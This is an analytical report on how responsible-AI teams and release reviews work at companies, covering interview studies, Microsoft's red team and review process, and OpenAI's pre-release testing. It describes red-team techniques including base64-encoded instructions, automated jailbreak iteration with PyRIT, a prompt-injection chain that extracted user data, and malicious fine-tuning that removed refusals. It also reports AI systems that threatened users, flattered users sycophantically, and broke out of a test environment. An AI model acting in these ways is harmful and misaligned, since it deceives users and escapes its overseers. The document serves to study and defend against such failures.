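Eleven of the 26 people Rakova and colleagues interviewed did their responsible-AI work as volunteers, outside their official jobs. Some had investigated possible bias in models already on the way to release, at some risk to their careers. In several cases, the company created a full-time team only after seeing what the volunteers had found. A few described stress. Some had left their organisations by the time the researchers submitted their paper, about a year after the interviews.

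Supplying tools creates unpaid work. An engineer in Deng and colleagues' study used her spare time to write a fairness guide for colleagues who kept asking her the same questions. It became standard reading for new employees but went out of date quickly, sometimes needing several major revisions within a week. Participants said that managers usually overlooked such work. Several of Wang and colleagues' interviewees spoke of burnout, and one noted that an engineer who dislikes a manager can change teams, but a company often has only one responsible-AI team.

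The work can also leave someone responsible for a decision they have no authority to make. A man who had started the AI ethics work at his company told Ali and colleagues that he left because he expected to find a serious problem near a launch and have to tell the team to pull out. He would have had no protection for doing so, and he thought people in that position were often too junior for it. Ethics staff from minority backgrounds described the most pressure, because they felt most obliged to speak up and faced the greatest risk when they did.

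Others lowered their aims so that colleagues would stay willing to talk to them. One of Wang and colleagues' interviewees said, "We try not to be a gate," and preferred to be "a steering wheel". The interviewee accepted that this meant never achieving the radical changes they wanted, but thought being ignored would be worse.

### The case for supplying tools

The best argument for toolkits is that responsible-AI staff are too few to work with every team. An employee of a large financial company told Wang and colleagues that thousands of teams there work on thousands of models at any time, and that about 80% of the models never leave the experimental stage. A small responsible-AI team could not follow all of these models from the start, but people can use its tools without meeting the people who made them.

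Helping product teams should also give a responsible-AI team access that it is unlikely to get if it appears only in the last two weeks before launch, to object. The ethics staff in Ali and colleagues' study had their best experiences when a team consulted them at the idea stage, when a suggestion could still change the product's direction and nobody had to ask for a delay. One of Wang and colleagues' interviewees had seen resistant colleagues warm to someone who had been thoughtful and helpful for long enough. After the fairness questions went into the privacy form, people from other teams began to contact the data scientist's group because they wanted to work on fairness too.

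But most of these benefits come from contact between people. A product team can download an open-source toolkit and run it without telling anyone. To learn about plans early, a responsible-AI team probably has to run the tool as a service, for instance by helping with the tests, reading the results or maintaining the system that stores them. That takes staff time the toolkit was supposed to save.

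### The box-ticking criticism and its reply

Critics argue that toolkits come to define what counts as an ethical problem. Wong and colleagues found that most of the 27 toolkits they studied treated ethics as technical work for individual engineers and data scientists, even when the documentation also described fairness as a social question. Users may then stop seeing the problems a toolkit leaves out as ethical problems. Many of the toolkits urged users to involve the people a system affects, but few explained how.

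The toolkits also offered little help to an employee whose manager disagreed. One set of cards encouraged any team member to raise a "Pause flag" when a feature felt wrong, but did not address who had the power to make a pause happen. Another guide left executives to resolve stalemates. Only one of the 27 toolkits included material on how employees could organise to gain power at work.

In the lending example, a toolkit can even weaken the responsible-AI team that supplies it. If the product team chooses the approval-rate metric, it can record a disparity of zero, attach the result to the launch documents and release the model. If the responsible-AI team then objects on behalf of the 100 rejected women, it has to argue against a score from its own software. Some of Deng and colleagues' participants knew about this problem, including a product manager who said that fairness scores made it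 much easier to talk to data scientists but lost many of the nuances.

Some of Ali and colleagues' interviewees defended checklists, saying that a form is useful even if it fixes nothing itself, as long as it brings a product to the attention of expert reviewers who can then talk to the team. At a few companies, product teams had to complete an impact assessment early in development, and a product classed as a "sensitive use" needed a committee's approval. Staff there mostly liked the arrangement. Wong and colleagues do not want companies to abandon toolkits either, and suggest that toolkits should help employees make the case to management for more time and resources.

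This reply is convincing where the reviewers read the forms and can refuse approval, because the form helps the committee decide where to look. The form may change little where reviewers can only make recommendations. Ali and colleagues cite a survey of algorithm auditors in which 80% said some of their recommendations had not been implemented.

Most of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees imagined a future in which new features needed a responsible-AI review before release. In a workshop the researchers ran at a machine-learning conference, several groups went further. They wanted people at many levels of a company to be able to veto AI systems without being overruled, and they did not expect better tools to provide that power.

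### What interviews cannot show

All these interviewees chose to take part. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people for their 25 interviews, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice. Researchers found participants largely through their own contacts and earlier participants, so the studies may share some of the same people. Several researchers also worked in the field, at companies such as Google, Microsoft, Accenture and Spotify. That probably helped them gain interviewees' trust, but it may also have given them similar views of the problem.

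Most of the accounts come from responsible-AI workers describing their own work. Someone whose advice a product team rejected may remember the advice as better than it was, and a product manager might say that it came too late or was too vague to use. Ali and colleagues did interview four people who worked on machine learning without a focus on responsible AI, including the director who had never needed the fairness team.

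The studies also provide little evidence about the companies that build the most advanced models. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) included interviews with research scientists at such companies and touched on deployment decisions, but its main subject was the automation of AI research. The findings on voluntary toolkits may not apply to staff who run misuse classifiers at these companies.

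The accounts are hard to check because researchers removed the names of people, companies and products so that employees could speak freely. Outsiders can't look up which launches the social media company postponed, how long each was delayed, or whether the product was any safer when it came out.

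## Microsoft's central red team and safety review

The responsible-AI staff in the interview studies mostly supplied tools that product teams could ignore. Microsoft has published toolkits of that kind, but it also requires a central review before its product teams release a generative AI product. The Office of Responsible AI writes the rules and handles the hardest cases. The AI Red Team attacks models and products before release, and engineers run the shared testing and record-keeping software. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), teams submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features for review between July 2025 and June 2026.

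Most public information about this system comes from Microsoft, which describes the steps a product goes through in much more detail than any disputes during the review.

### The rules and the review

The Responsible AI Standard is Microsoft's internal rulebook for AI. The company wrote it in 2019, published a revised version in 2022 and has now rewritten it again, with help from more than 80 employees in over 30 teams. Every AI model, platform and application must meet its core requirements, and some must meet extra ones, such as those that act on a user's behalf or hold long personal conversations. A team that adds memory to a chatbot would probably have to follow the new Sensitive Interactions Policy, which requires stronger protection for young users and measures to stop the chatbot behaving like a person.

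According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024), work on a generative product starts with a mandatory impact assessment, in which the team identifies possible harms and ways to reduce them. Before release, specialists from elsewhere in the company review the team's tests and safeguards, and can recommend or require changes.

An internal workflow tool launched in 2024 collects the Standard's requirements and stores the documents teams produce to meet them. Employees answer a few factual questions about a product, and the tool selects the requirements that apply. A dashboard shows which parts of the company have started using the tool and which requirements they have completed. Managers can therefore see when a team has skipped a step, but Microsoft does not say that the tool can block a release.

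Microsoft requires a further review for what it calls Sensitive Uses. These include systems that could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. A product team must notify the Office of Responsible AI of any such use, according to Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission. A group with backgrounds in fields such as engineering, law and social science then works with the team and usually adds requirements to those in the Standard. The group has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019, over 450 of them in the year to June 2026.

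The Office also keeps a list of restricted uses. When the European Union banned practices such as social scoring, Microsoft added restrictions so that its staff would not design or deploy systems for them. If a Microsoft team wants to deploy another company's AI application for a restricted use, the deployment "cannot proceed". This is the clearest blocking power described in Microsoft's documents, but it depends on what a system is for, so a permitted product does not become restricted by doing badly in testing.

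### How the red team works

Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018, at first to look for security flaws in older kinds of machine learning. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that by October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products, including both models and complete applications such as the Copilot assistants.

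The team is independent of the product groups and tests the products Microsoft considers riskiest, including every flagship model added to its Azure OpenAI Service in 2024. Testers start with a possible harm and work back to the attacks that might cause it. They consider what the system can do. For example, a large model may follow harmful instructions written in base64, which encodes text as letters and numbers, but a small model may not understand them, so testing it that way would waste time. They also consider where people will use the system, since the same model is more dangerous when it summarises patient records than when it helps someone write a story.

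The team had too many products to test entirely by hand, so it built PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Toolkit. A tester gives it a goal, such as getting a chatbot to write a phishing email. PyRIT can then take a set of starting prompts, rewrite or encode them, send them to the chatbot, use another model to improve the attempts that failed, and score the answers. A chatbot may refuse a request once and accept it the next time, so testers can also run the same attack many times to measure how often it works.

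Bullwinkel and colleagues call this "a major shift" from fully manual testing but do not say what share of the work PyRIT does. They report that software judges hate speech or explicit sexual content fairly well, but that the team relies on specialists in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. People also design the more elaborate attacks. In one operation, testers used prompts in less common languages to discover a system's internal functions. They then hid instructions in material the system would read so that it wrote a script to run those functions, and used the script to extract private user data.

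The red team only identifies risks. Product teams have the staff and budget to fix them, and they decide how. When testers found that a video-processing service used an outdated component that could give attackers access to internal systems, the service's engineers updated the component and isolated it from the network.

Microsoft tested its Phi family of small language models in repeated rounds. The red team attacked a release candidate, the model team used the results to prepare new training data, and the red team attacked the retrained version. After several rounds, the Phi-3 models produced on average 75% less harmful content, according to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025). The model team worked with responsible-AI specialists to decide when the models were safe enough to release, partly by comparing them with similar models already on the market. A standard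 like this becomes easier to meet if competitors release less safe models.

Microsoft also supplies misuse classifiers, which it calls content filters. They screen prompts and answers for material such as violence, self-harm and sexual content, and newer ones screen for attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. Microsoft builds the filters into its Azure OpenAI Service, and customers need its approval to configure them fully. Microsoft's own product teams can add filters to suit their product.

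### Who can stop a release

The table lists what each part of the system requires of a product team. It includes the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body that Microsoft and OpenAI set up to review OpenAI's most capable models.

| Part | Does a product team have to use it? | Can it stop a release? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI Standard | Yes | Yes, for restricted uses | The Office of Responsible AI defines those uses |
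| Pre-release review | Yes, for generative AI | Reviewers can set requirements | A vice-president in each division answers for compliance |
| Sensitive Uses review | Yes, if the product meets one of the criteria | It can add requirements | The Sensitive Uses team |
| Workflow tool | Microsoft tracks which teams have adopted it | No | No one; it keeps the record |
| AI Red Team | Yes, for high-risk products | Only if others act on its findings | The product team chooses the fix |
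| PyRIT | No | No | Whoever runs the test |
| Content filters | On by default | No, they block single requests | Microsoft, when a customer wants full control |
| Deployment Safety Board | Yes, for models above agreed thresholds | On paper, yes | Microsoft and OpenAI together |

Outsiders can't easily tell who could refuse to sign off on most releases. The vice-presidents who are responsible for compliance work in the divisions that build the products, so they may have to choose between the rules and their own division's launch. The Responsible AI Council is above them and is led by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. It meets quarterly, too seldom to rule on each launch.

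Microsoft is clearer about who decides whether to deploy its most capable models. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, published in February 2025, the executives responsible for AI governance, or people they appoint, receive a recommendation and make the final decision. The company also says it will pause if it cannot reduce a serious risk enough. The red team's results are part of the evidence for this decision, but the executives have the authority to stop a launch.

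The Deployment Safety Board seems to have had more formal power than any of Microsoft's internal reviewers. Microsoft (2023) described it in a document for the British government's AI Safety Summit. Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on capability thresholds, and the board had to review any model that crossed one before it was first released or used in a product. Staff at both companies prepared documents on the risks and the tests they had run. Microsoft then separately reviewed each product that used the model. The board had begun this work in 2021 and had reviewed several models, including GPT-4.

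A case from 2022 suggests that the board could not always enforce this. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested its Bing search engine in India with an unreleased GPT-4 model, without the board's approval. He also said that the board did nothing to stop a wider release when it found out. Microsoft first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model, then acknowledged that it had used an early GPT-4 without the board's prior approval. Microsoft ran the servers, and the board could review only what the companies brought to it.

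### What the review has changed

There seems to be no public record of Microsoft's red team or safety review delaying a release, but Microsoft describes several products that the review changed.

Copilot Voice, which lets people talk to Microsoft's assistant, went through a Sensitive Uses review before its release in October 2024. Internal and external red teams tested the underlying model and the finished product. One of the risks was that the system might imitate a real person's voice, so the product team made it block any output that differs too much from the available voices.

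Smart Impression drafts the summary section of a radiologist's report. To meet the Sensitive Uses team's requirements, the product team left the feature off by default and blocked drafts from entering a patient's record until a radiologist had approved them. Many hospitals would probably have insisted on this anyway, and Microsoft does not say whether the product team had planned a looser design.

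A review of child safety risks in MAI-Image-1, an image generator launched in autumn 2025, found that the model sometimes added children to a picture when the user had not mentioned any, for instance when asked for people on a trampoline. The team made the filter stricter, although it knew this would block some harmless images. It did not need to delay the launch, because changing a filter's threshold is much quicker than retraining a model.

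These examples come from case studies that Microsoft chose to show the process working. A company is unlikely to publish cases in which a product team refused a requirement or reviewers gave way. Delays may also be hard to see from outside, because Microsoft often releases products in stages. Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and schedule meetings, reached a limited group of customers in late March 2026 and became generally available in June. Microsoft says it used the time to collect feedback and check the safeguards, but the three-month gap is not evidence that a reviewer asked for a delay.

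Outsiders have had more visible effects on Microsoft's launch dates. In June 2024 the company postponed Recall, a Windows feature that takes regular snapshots of the user's screen, a few days before its planned release, after outside security researchers showed how easily an attacker could read the stored data. The Bing chatbot went through extensive red teaming before Microsoft opened a limited preview in February 2023, but it still threatened some users, and Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations.

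### The ethics and society team

In March 2023, a month after the Bing launch, the technology newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off its entire ethics and society team. The layoffs were part of a company-wide cut of 10,000 jobs. The team had helped product designers apply Microsoft's AI principles and created a role-playing game, Judgment Call, in which designers imagined the harms a product might cause. It had about 30 members in 2020, but a reorganisation in October 2022 left it with about seven.

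Microsoft said it had spent six years increasing the number of people in its product teams and the Office of Responsible AI who were accountable for its principles. According to Platformer, a vice-president had told the team at the time of the reorganisation that senior executives were pressing hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly.

The Office of Responsible AI and the AI Red Team survived, as did a network of staff inside the product divisions who help colleagues follow the rules. Microsoft says its responsible-AI community grew from 350 people to over 400 in the second half of 2023, although the count includes people who also have other jobs.

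The groups that survived wrote rules that product teams had to follow or did testing that the company required, whereas the ethics and society team mostly offered help. Hickson's theory would predict that such a team is easier to close, because launches could go ahead without it. One case cannot prove this, and Microsoft may have cut the team mainly to save money.

### When product teams test themselves

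Much of the testing at Microsoft has moved to product teams, because the central red team cannot keep up with the number of releases.

In 2024 the red team carried out 67 operations, while product teams submitted more than 1,300 generative AI cases for review, or about 19 per operation. The team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, but there were nearly 2,500 cases in the year to June 2026, or about 25 per operation. The comparison is rough because the periods differ, one operation can cover several products, and many cases are small updates, but most releases clearly do not get their own operation.

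Product teams therefore do their own red-teaming, with tools and guidance from the central team. Microsoft reports that the team also trained 1,500 security and AI professionals from inside and outside the company in 2024. Anyone can download PyRIT for free, and since April 2025 Microsoft has offered PyRIT's automated attacks to customers through its Azure AI Foundry platform.

This extends the red team's influence over how people test. An attack the team develops for one product can become part of the test for hundreds of others, including products the team will never see. The team can then spend its time on risks that no existing test covers, such as an attacker tricking an agent into remembering false information. Bullwinkel and colleagues want their operations to lead to new benchmarks that other teams can run.

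But a product team that can run its own tests no longer needs to wait for the red team. In Emerson's terms, the tool gives it another source of testing. The red team supplied that tool and can't easily take it back, because PyRIT's code is public. The product team also has a stake in the result. It chooses which attacks to run and when to stop, and a short, easy test produces much the same paperwork as a thorough one.

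After launching MAI-Image-1, the group that makes Microsoft's image models built its own safety-testing platform, which it used for MAI-Image-2 in spring 2026. Microsoft says the platform complements central testing, and MAI-Image-2 still had to pass central evaluations before it reached Azure customers. But if those evaluations were late, the group could now show executives its own results.

Self-testing can still delay a release. The Microsoft staff who run a customer-service agent on the company's website use Foundry's automated tests and halt deployment if the agent misses a set standard. The rule applies to every update and doesn't require a safety specialist to object. It resembles Google's error budget, except that Microsoft does not say who sets the standard or whether the team can lower it.

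Independence is the one thing a product team cannot provide for itself. As long as Microsoft requires independent red-teaming for high-risk products, the teams building them depend on the central testers, however good their own tools are. Other product teams can choose whether to use the red team.

The most important decision may therefore be which products count as high-risk. That depends partly on rules that the Office of Responsible AI helps write and partly on the information the product team enters in the workflow tool. Microsoft has added quality checks to this step, presumably because a wrong answer could give a risky product a lighter review.

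The red team's limited capacity could also affect how Microsoft defines high-risk. If 5% of 2,500 cases counted as high-risk and each needed its own operation, the team would have to carry out 125 operations a year, roughly a quarter more than in 2025. Microsoft could hire more testers, let some products wait or count fewer products as high-risk. Making products wait would delay launches even when the red team had found no problems, which would give managers good reason to narrow the definition.

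Handing out tools relieves that pressure, but fewer product teams then have to speak to the red team before they launch.

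## OpenAI's pre-release tests, 2024–2025

Microsoft's product teams can now do much of their own safety testing, while specialist staff at OpenAI tested new models for the most dangerous capabilities in 2024 and 2025. OpenAI employees ran tests before each of the four releases described here, but the company is known to have postponed only one of them for safety reasons. The comparison helps to separate the effect of controlling the tests from the effect of setting the release date.

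### GPT-4o: one week of tests

In October 2023, OpenAI announced its Preparedness team, which studies catastrophic risks. The company defined these as incidents that could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage or kill or severely harm many people. In the first version of its frontier safety framework, OpenAI assigned the team to run evaluations and report to the Safety Advisory Group, a new body that advises the company's leaders on whether a model needs changes. GPT-4o, a model that handles text, sound and images, was the company's first big chance to use the framework.

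In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders (the Sun Journal reprinted the article). The report cited three people who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. Testers then completed the evaluations in a single week, despite employees' complaints.

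OpenAI disputed little of this. A member of the Preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, agreed that the tests took a week and that the timing was "squeezed", but said a week was enough to complete them. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said the company had not cut corners and had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. The employees who complained had expected the model to pass.

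To meet the date, the Preparedness team had held dry runs for several weeks so that testing could begin as soon as the model arrived. It spent hundreds of thousands of dollars booking human evaluators in different cities, and it warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results.

The team member had also agreed on a fallback plan in April with company leaders, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

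Under this plan, a bad result would have changed which version the public received, but it need not have delayed the launch. Suppose there was a 2% chance of an alarming result and, without the plan, a 50% chance that leaders would respond by postponing the launch. The company would have had a 1% chance of releasing a dangerous version and a 1% chance of a delay. With the plan, both chances fall to zero if leaders keep their word and the earlier version is safe. The public is better off, but the safety team has less influence over the date because it has helped arrange a substitute for the model it might have objected to.

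Jan Leike, who had helped lead another OpenAI safety team, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The Preparedness team member told the Post the team was rethinking its whole approach. Held said the company had committed to allowing more time in future.

### Who could delay a release

In the same month as the GPT-4o launch, OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee. At first, the committee had 90 days to review the company's safeguards and could only make recommendations to the full board. Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* that in September 2024 the chief executive left the committee and it gained the authority to delay launches. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) named Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as its chair.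 The other members were Adam D'Angelo, co-founder of the question-and-answer site Quora, the retired general Paul Nakasone, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, describes how a decision should pass from testers to the board. It defines two levels of capability. A model with High capability would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, for example by helping people with only basic technical training make a known biological weapon. A model with Critical capability would create a new kind of threat. OpenAI commits not to release a High model without sufficient safeguards, and to have safeguards for a Critical model even during development.

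For a new frontier model, the steps are:

1. Staff run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report.
2. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it isn't sure, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as testing by human experts or an outside laboratory study.
3. If the model has reached High, staff describe the planned protections in a Safeguards Report. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence or find the protections insufficient.
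4. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision.
5. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

The Safety Advisory Group advises on launches, while the chief executive and the board can stop them. Leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms and choose its chair, who makes its final decisions. Leaders can also make decisions without the group. OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster", meaning it cannot delay a launch by failing to reach a view. Its recommendations are supposed to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

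The group has some indirect protection. OpenAI records its decisions and reasons, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation. A chief executive who overrules the group might have to explain the decision to staff and directors.

The board committee has more power but less contact with the tests. Company leaders brief it on major releases, and it sometimes meets safety staff. Its members have careers elsewhere and can hardly follow every release candidate. It is probably better at refusing an obviously dangerous launch than at noticing that testers needed another week. There seems to be no public record of it delaying a release in 2024 or 2025.

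It also matters a great deal who decides that a threshold has been crossed. Outside safety experts told Fortune (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, 2026) that OpenAI's own rules should have required it to pause development of models that had broken out of a test environment and hacked another company.

### o3 and the speed of automated tests

On 11 April 2025, shortly before OpenAI released its reasoning model o3, the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that testers feared the company was rushing out its technology without sufficient safeguards. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary of the report, eight people familiar with the matter said that staff and groups had recently had just days to assess OpenAI's models. They also said that testing had fewer resources and was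 less thorough.

The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and days for o3. The Financial Times's sources said the company wanted to keep up with competitors such as Meta, Google and xAI.

OpenAI attributes its faster testing to automation. It announced its revised framework in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), four days after the Financial Times report. The company said it could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and had built automated evaluations that could "keep up with this faster cadence". Experts would still check in depth that the automated tests measured the right things. The news article *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements if a rival lab* (2025) contrasted this with the Financial Times's account.

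Both accounts could be true. Automated tests do save time, and a safety team can still end up with less time than it needs.

Suppose that testing a model properly takes 20 working days: 12 to put questions to the model and mark its answers by hand, 5 to investigate the surprising answers and 3 to write the report. A new evaluation platform cuts the questioning and marking to 1 day, so the same work takes 9 days. But a manager who has heard that the tests "take a day" may allow 4 days in the next launch plan, which leaves no time to investigate the surprising answers after 1 day of testing and 3 days of writing.

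Slow tests also gave the team unscheduled time. Some staff could start looking into odd answers while others were still marking. The launch had to wait for the marking to finish, so nobody had to argue for a delay. Once the platform returns every score overnight, a tester who wants another week has to ask for it and explain why.

Faster tests may also lead the company to release more often. In the example, four releases a year took 80 days of testing by hand, or 20 days each. The platform cuts this to 9 days each, but if the company moves to twelve releases a year and the safety team stays the same size, the team will have fewer than 7 days for each release.

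Under Hickson's theory, the platform should make its owners more powerful because more releases now depend on them. But the owners will find it harder to delay any single release, because the tests are no longer the slow part of the process.

There is still a good case for automation. Staff can run the tests on every saved version of a model from early in training and learn of a problem weeks before launch. That would have helped with GPT-4o, which the team had to wait for and then test in a rush. Automated tests also treat every model the same way and free experts to work on harder questions.

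Whether that happens depends on who gets the days that the platform saves. A company could protect them with a rule, such as requiring at least five working days between the last test result and the release decision. OpenAI's framework has no such minimum. If the automated scores stay below the agreed thresholds, the Safety Advisory Group may recommend no further action, so it decides whether to request a deep dive. It can do so near a launch date, but its members know that the request could delay the launch. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, calls the tests described in OpenAI's published reports "a mixed bag".

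Short testing is more likely to make a model look too weak than too strong. OpenAI accepts in its Preparedness Framework that one round of testing gives a lower bound on what a model can do, because users keep finding better ways to draw out its abilities. It judged o3 below High capability in both biology and cybersecurity. That may well have been right, but outsiders can't tell whether another month of testing would have changed the result. By July 2025 the company was treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High capability in biology.

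None of these accounts mentions a safety delay to o3 or names the person who set its release date. They describe a testing period that fitted the launch plan, as GPT-4o's had, but this time the testers' own tools gave OpenAI a reason to think that days of testing were enough.

### The update that flattered its users

One of OpenAI's regular updates to ChatGPT's models went wrong in April 2025, although no shortage of time was reported. The update made GPT-4o sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. The model also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

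OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how a ChatGPT update became sycophantic. In the last stage of training, scores called reward signals push a model towards some of its answers and away from others, based on whether they are correct, helpful and safe, among other things. For this update, staff added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, changed the use of memory, and included more recent data. Each change looked like an improvement when tested separately, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

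The candidate then generally did well on offline evaluations, which are sets of test questions that staff run before any user sees the model. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Those who tried it seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and also covered sensitive subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also tested for hallucination (making things up) and deception, but used those tests mainly to track its progress.

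OpenAI also asks experienced model designers to talk to each new version, in what it calls "vibe checks". Some said the behaviour felt slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style.

When the scores and the testers disagreed, OpenAI went with the scores, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and A/B tests overrule the human ones. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, was more sympathetic, noting that strange models are common during development, that it can be very hard to say what is wrong with one, and that a company looks at something like hundreds of signals before a release. Acting on a few people's unease feels risky when nearly everything else looks good.

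But the A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault. People tend to like flattery in the short term, and one of the test's measures was how often users pressed thumbs-up. Data from the same buttons had helped teach the model to please users, so the test partly measured how well it had learned to do so.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Researchers at the company were also studying related problems, such as people becoming emotionally reliant on a chatbot. But the release process had no test for sycophancy, so the testers' vague discomfort was the only sign that the model fell short of the Model Spec.

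The Safety Advisory Group probably had no part in the decision. Under the framework, the group reviews an incremental update only if it raises the model's capabilities unexpectedly, and this update made the model more agreeable but not more dangerous in the framework's sense. The designers who raised concerns were not responsible for any of the tests that could block a launch.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night staff changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

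In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and promised more ways for users to test models before release. In a fuller account three days later, it said it would test for sycophancy before releases and treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B testing look good".

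This gives testers' opinions a formal weight they did not have before, but it is much vaguer than Google's error budget, which starts from a number both teams accepted in advance. OpenAI did not say how many testers would have to object to stop a release, or who would decide. If three of twenty testers feel that a model is off, a product manager can reasonably ask whether that is enough.

### A model that OpenAI could not take back

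Altman announced on 31 March 2025 that OpenAI would publish an open-weight model within the year. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers and train it further. OpenAI had not released an open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019. In June it postponed the launch. According to ActuIA's *OpenAI delays launch of its open weight reasoning model again*, the company attributed the delay to an unexpected technical breakthrough that needed more time, not to safety.

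The second delay came in July. Altman wrote on X that the model had been due out the following week, but that OpenAI needed time to run additional safety tests and review "high-risk areas". He gave no new date. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* quotes him as explaining that once weights are out, "they can't be pulled back". The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reports that Aidan Clark, OpenAI's head of research for the model, made the same point, saying that it "can't be deprecated".

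The flattering update shows why it matters whether a company can withdraw a model after release. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model has a serious flaw which two more weeks of tests would find, and that the flaw would do one unit of harm a day. If the company runs the model itself and withdraws it after five days, the expected harm is 0.02 × 5, or 0.1 units. If people have downloaded the model and keep using it for two years, the expected harm is 0.02 × 730, or 14.6 units, so the same two weeks of testing would prevent 146 times as much. Being able to withdraw a hosted model helps less if the harm could be severe within hours.

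OpenAI also lacked its usual protections of screening what people typed and banning those who misused the model, because people could run it on their own computers. It had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, but users could train those refusals away. The important test therefore had to measure what the model could do after a determined person had altered it.

#### What the worst-case study did

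In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), all at OpenAI, took the role of an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch but could train an existing one further. The researchers called their method malicious fine-tuning and applied it to the larger of the two models OpenAI planned to release.

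OpenAI researchers first removed the model's refusals by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them. Its general abilities stayed about the same.

OpenAI then tried to make the model as dangerous as possible in biology. OpenAI trained it to search the web while working and to answer specialist questions in biology and chemistry. In early results, the model was worst at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so OpenAI used o3 to insert errors into published procedures and trained the model to spot them.

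For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which a player breaks into a deliberately weak system to find hidden text. It kept the hardest, professional-level puzzles for the final test. It also tested the model on simulated computer networks, where an attacker has to link many steps.

The biology training partly worked. The altered model answered written questions very well but did worse than human experts at correcting laboratory procedures. It beat o3 by one point on one biology test and did worse on all the others. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four further tests, on which the altered model did about as well as o3 on average. It was generally more capable than other open-weight models, usually by a small margin. On SecureBio's tests it scored 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, with web search.

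The cybersecurity training made little difference. The altered model scored below o3 on every test, and neither could complete a simulated network attack without hints. The altered model tended to waste time on slow commands or give up too early, and extra practice on hacking puzzles did not fix this. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them at least once.

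OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, so the researchers concluded that the altered model was below High too. The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI released the two models in August, at least two weeks after the release date it had abandoned. Wallace and colleagues write that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model".

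#### How far the study can be trusted

The study used OpenAI's best training methods and tested the model under harsher conditions than a normal release would face. It did not alter the rival models in the same way, so it probably underestimated their capabilities and overstated the OpenAI model's lead.

Wallace and colleagues could also have underestimated their own model. They admit that their training data was limited, their tools were simple, and most of their tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. An attacker could collect better data or give the model specialist hacking software. OpenAI had also removed much of the hazardous biology from the model's original training data, and someone might add it back. That may not help an attacker much, since the model scored similarly to o4-mini, which was trained on about twice as much biology data.

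The comparison with other open-weight models needs more caution. OpenAI argued that its model would add little to the danger because, on most tests, a rival model could already do about as well. Suppose each new open-weight model scores three points more than the last. Every company can truthfully call its own release a small step, but after ten releases the best model scores 30 points higher than at the start. Wallace and colleagues point out this problem and say companies should also consider the absolute level of risk. Microsoft's release standard for its Phi models has the same weakness.

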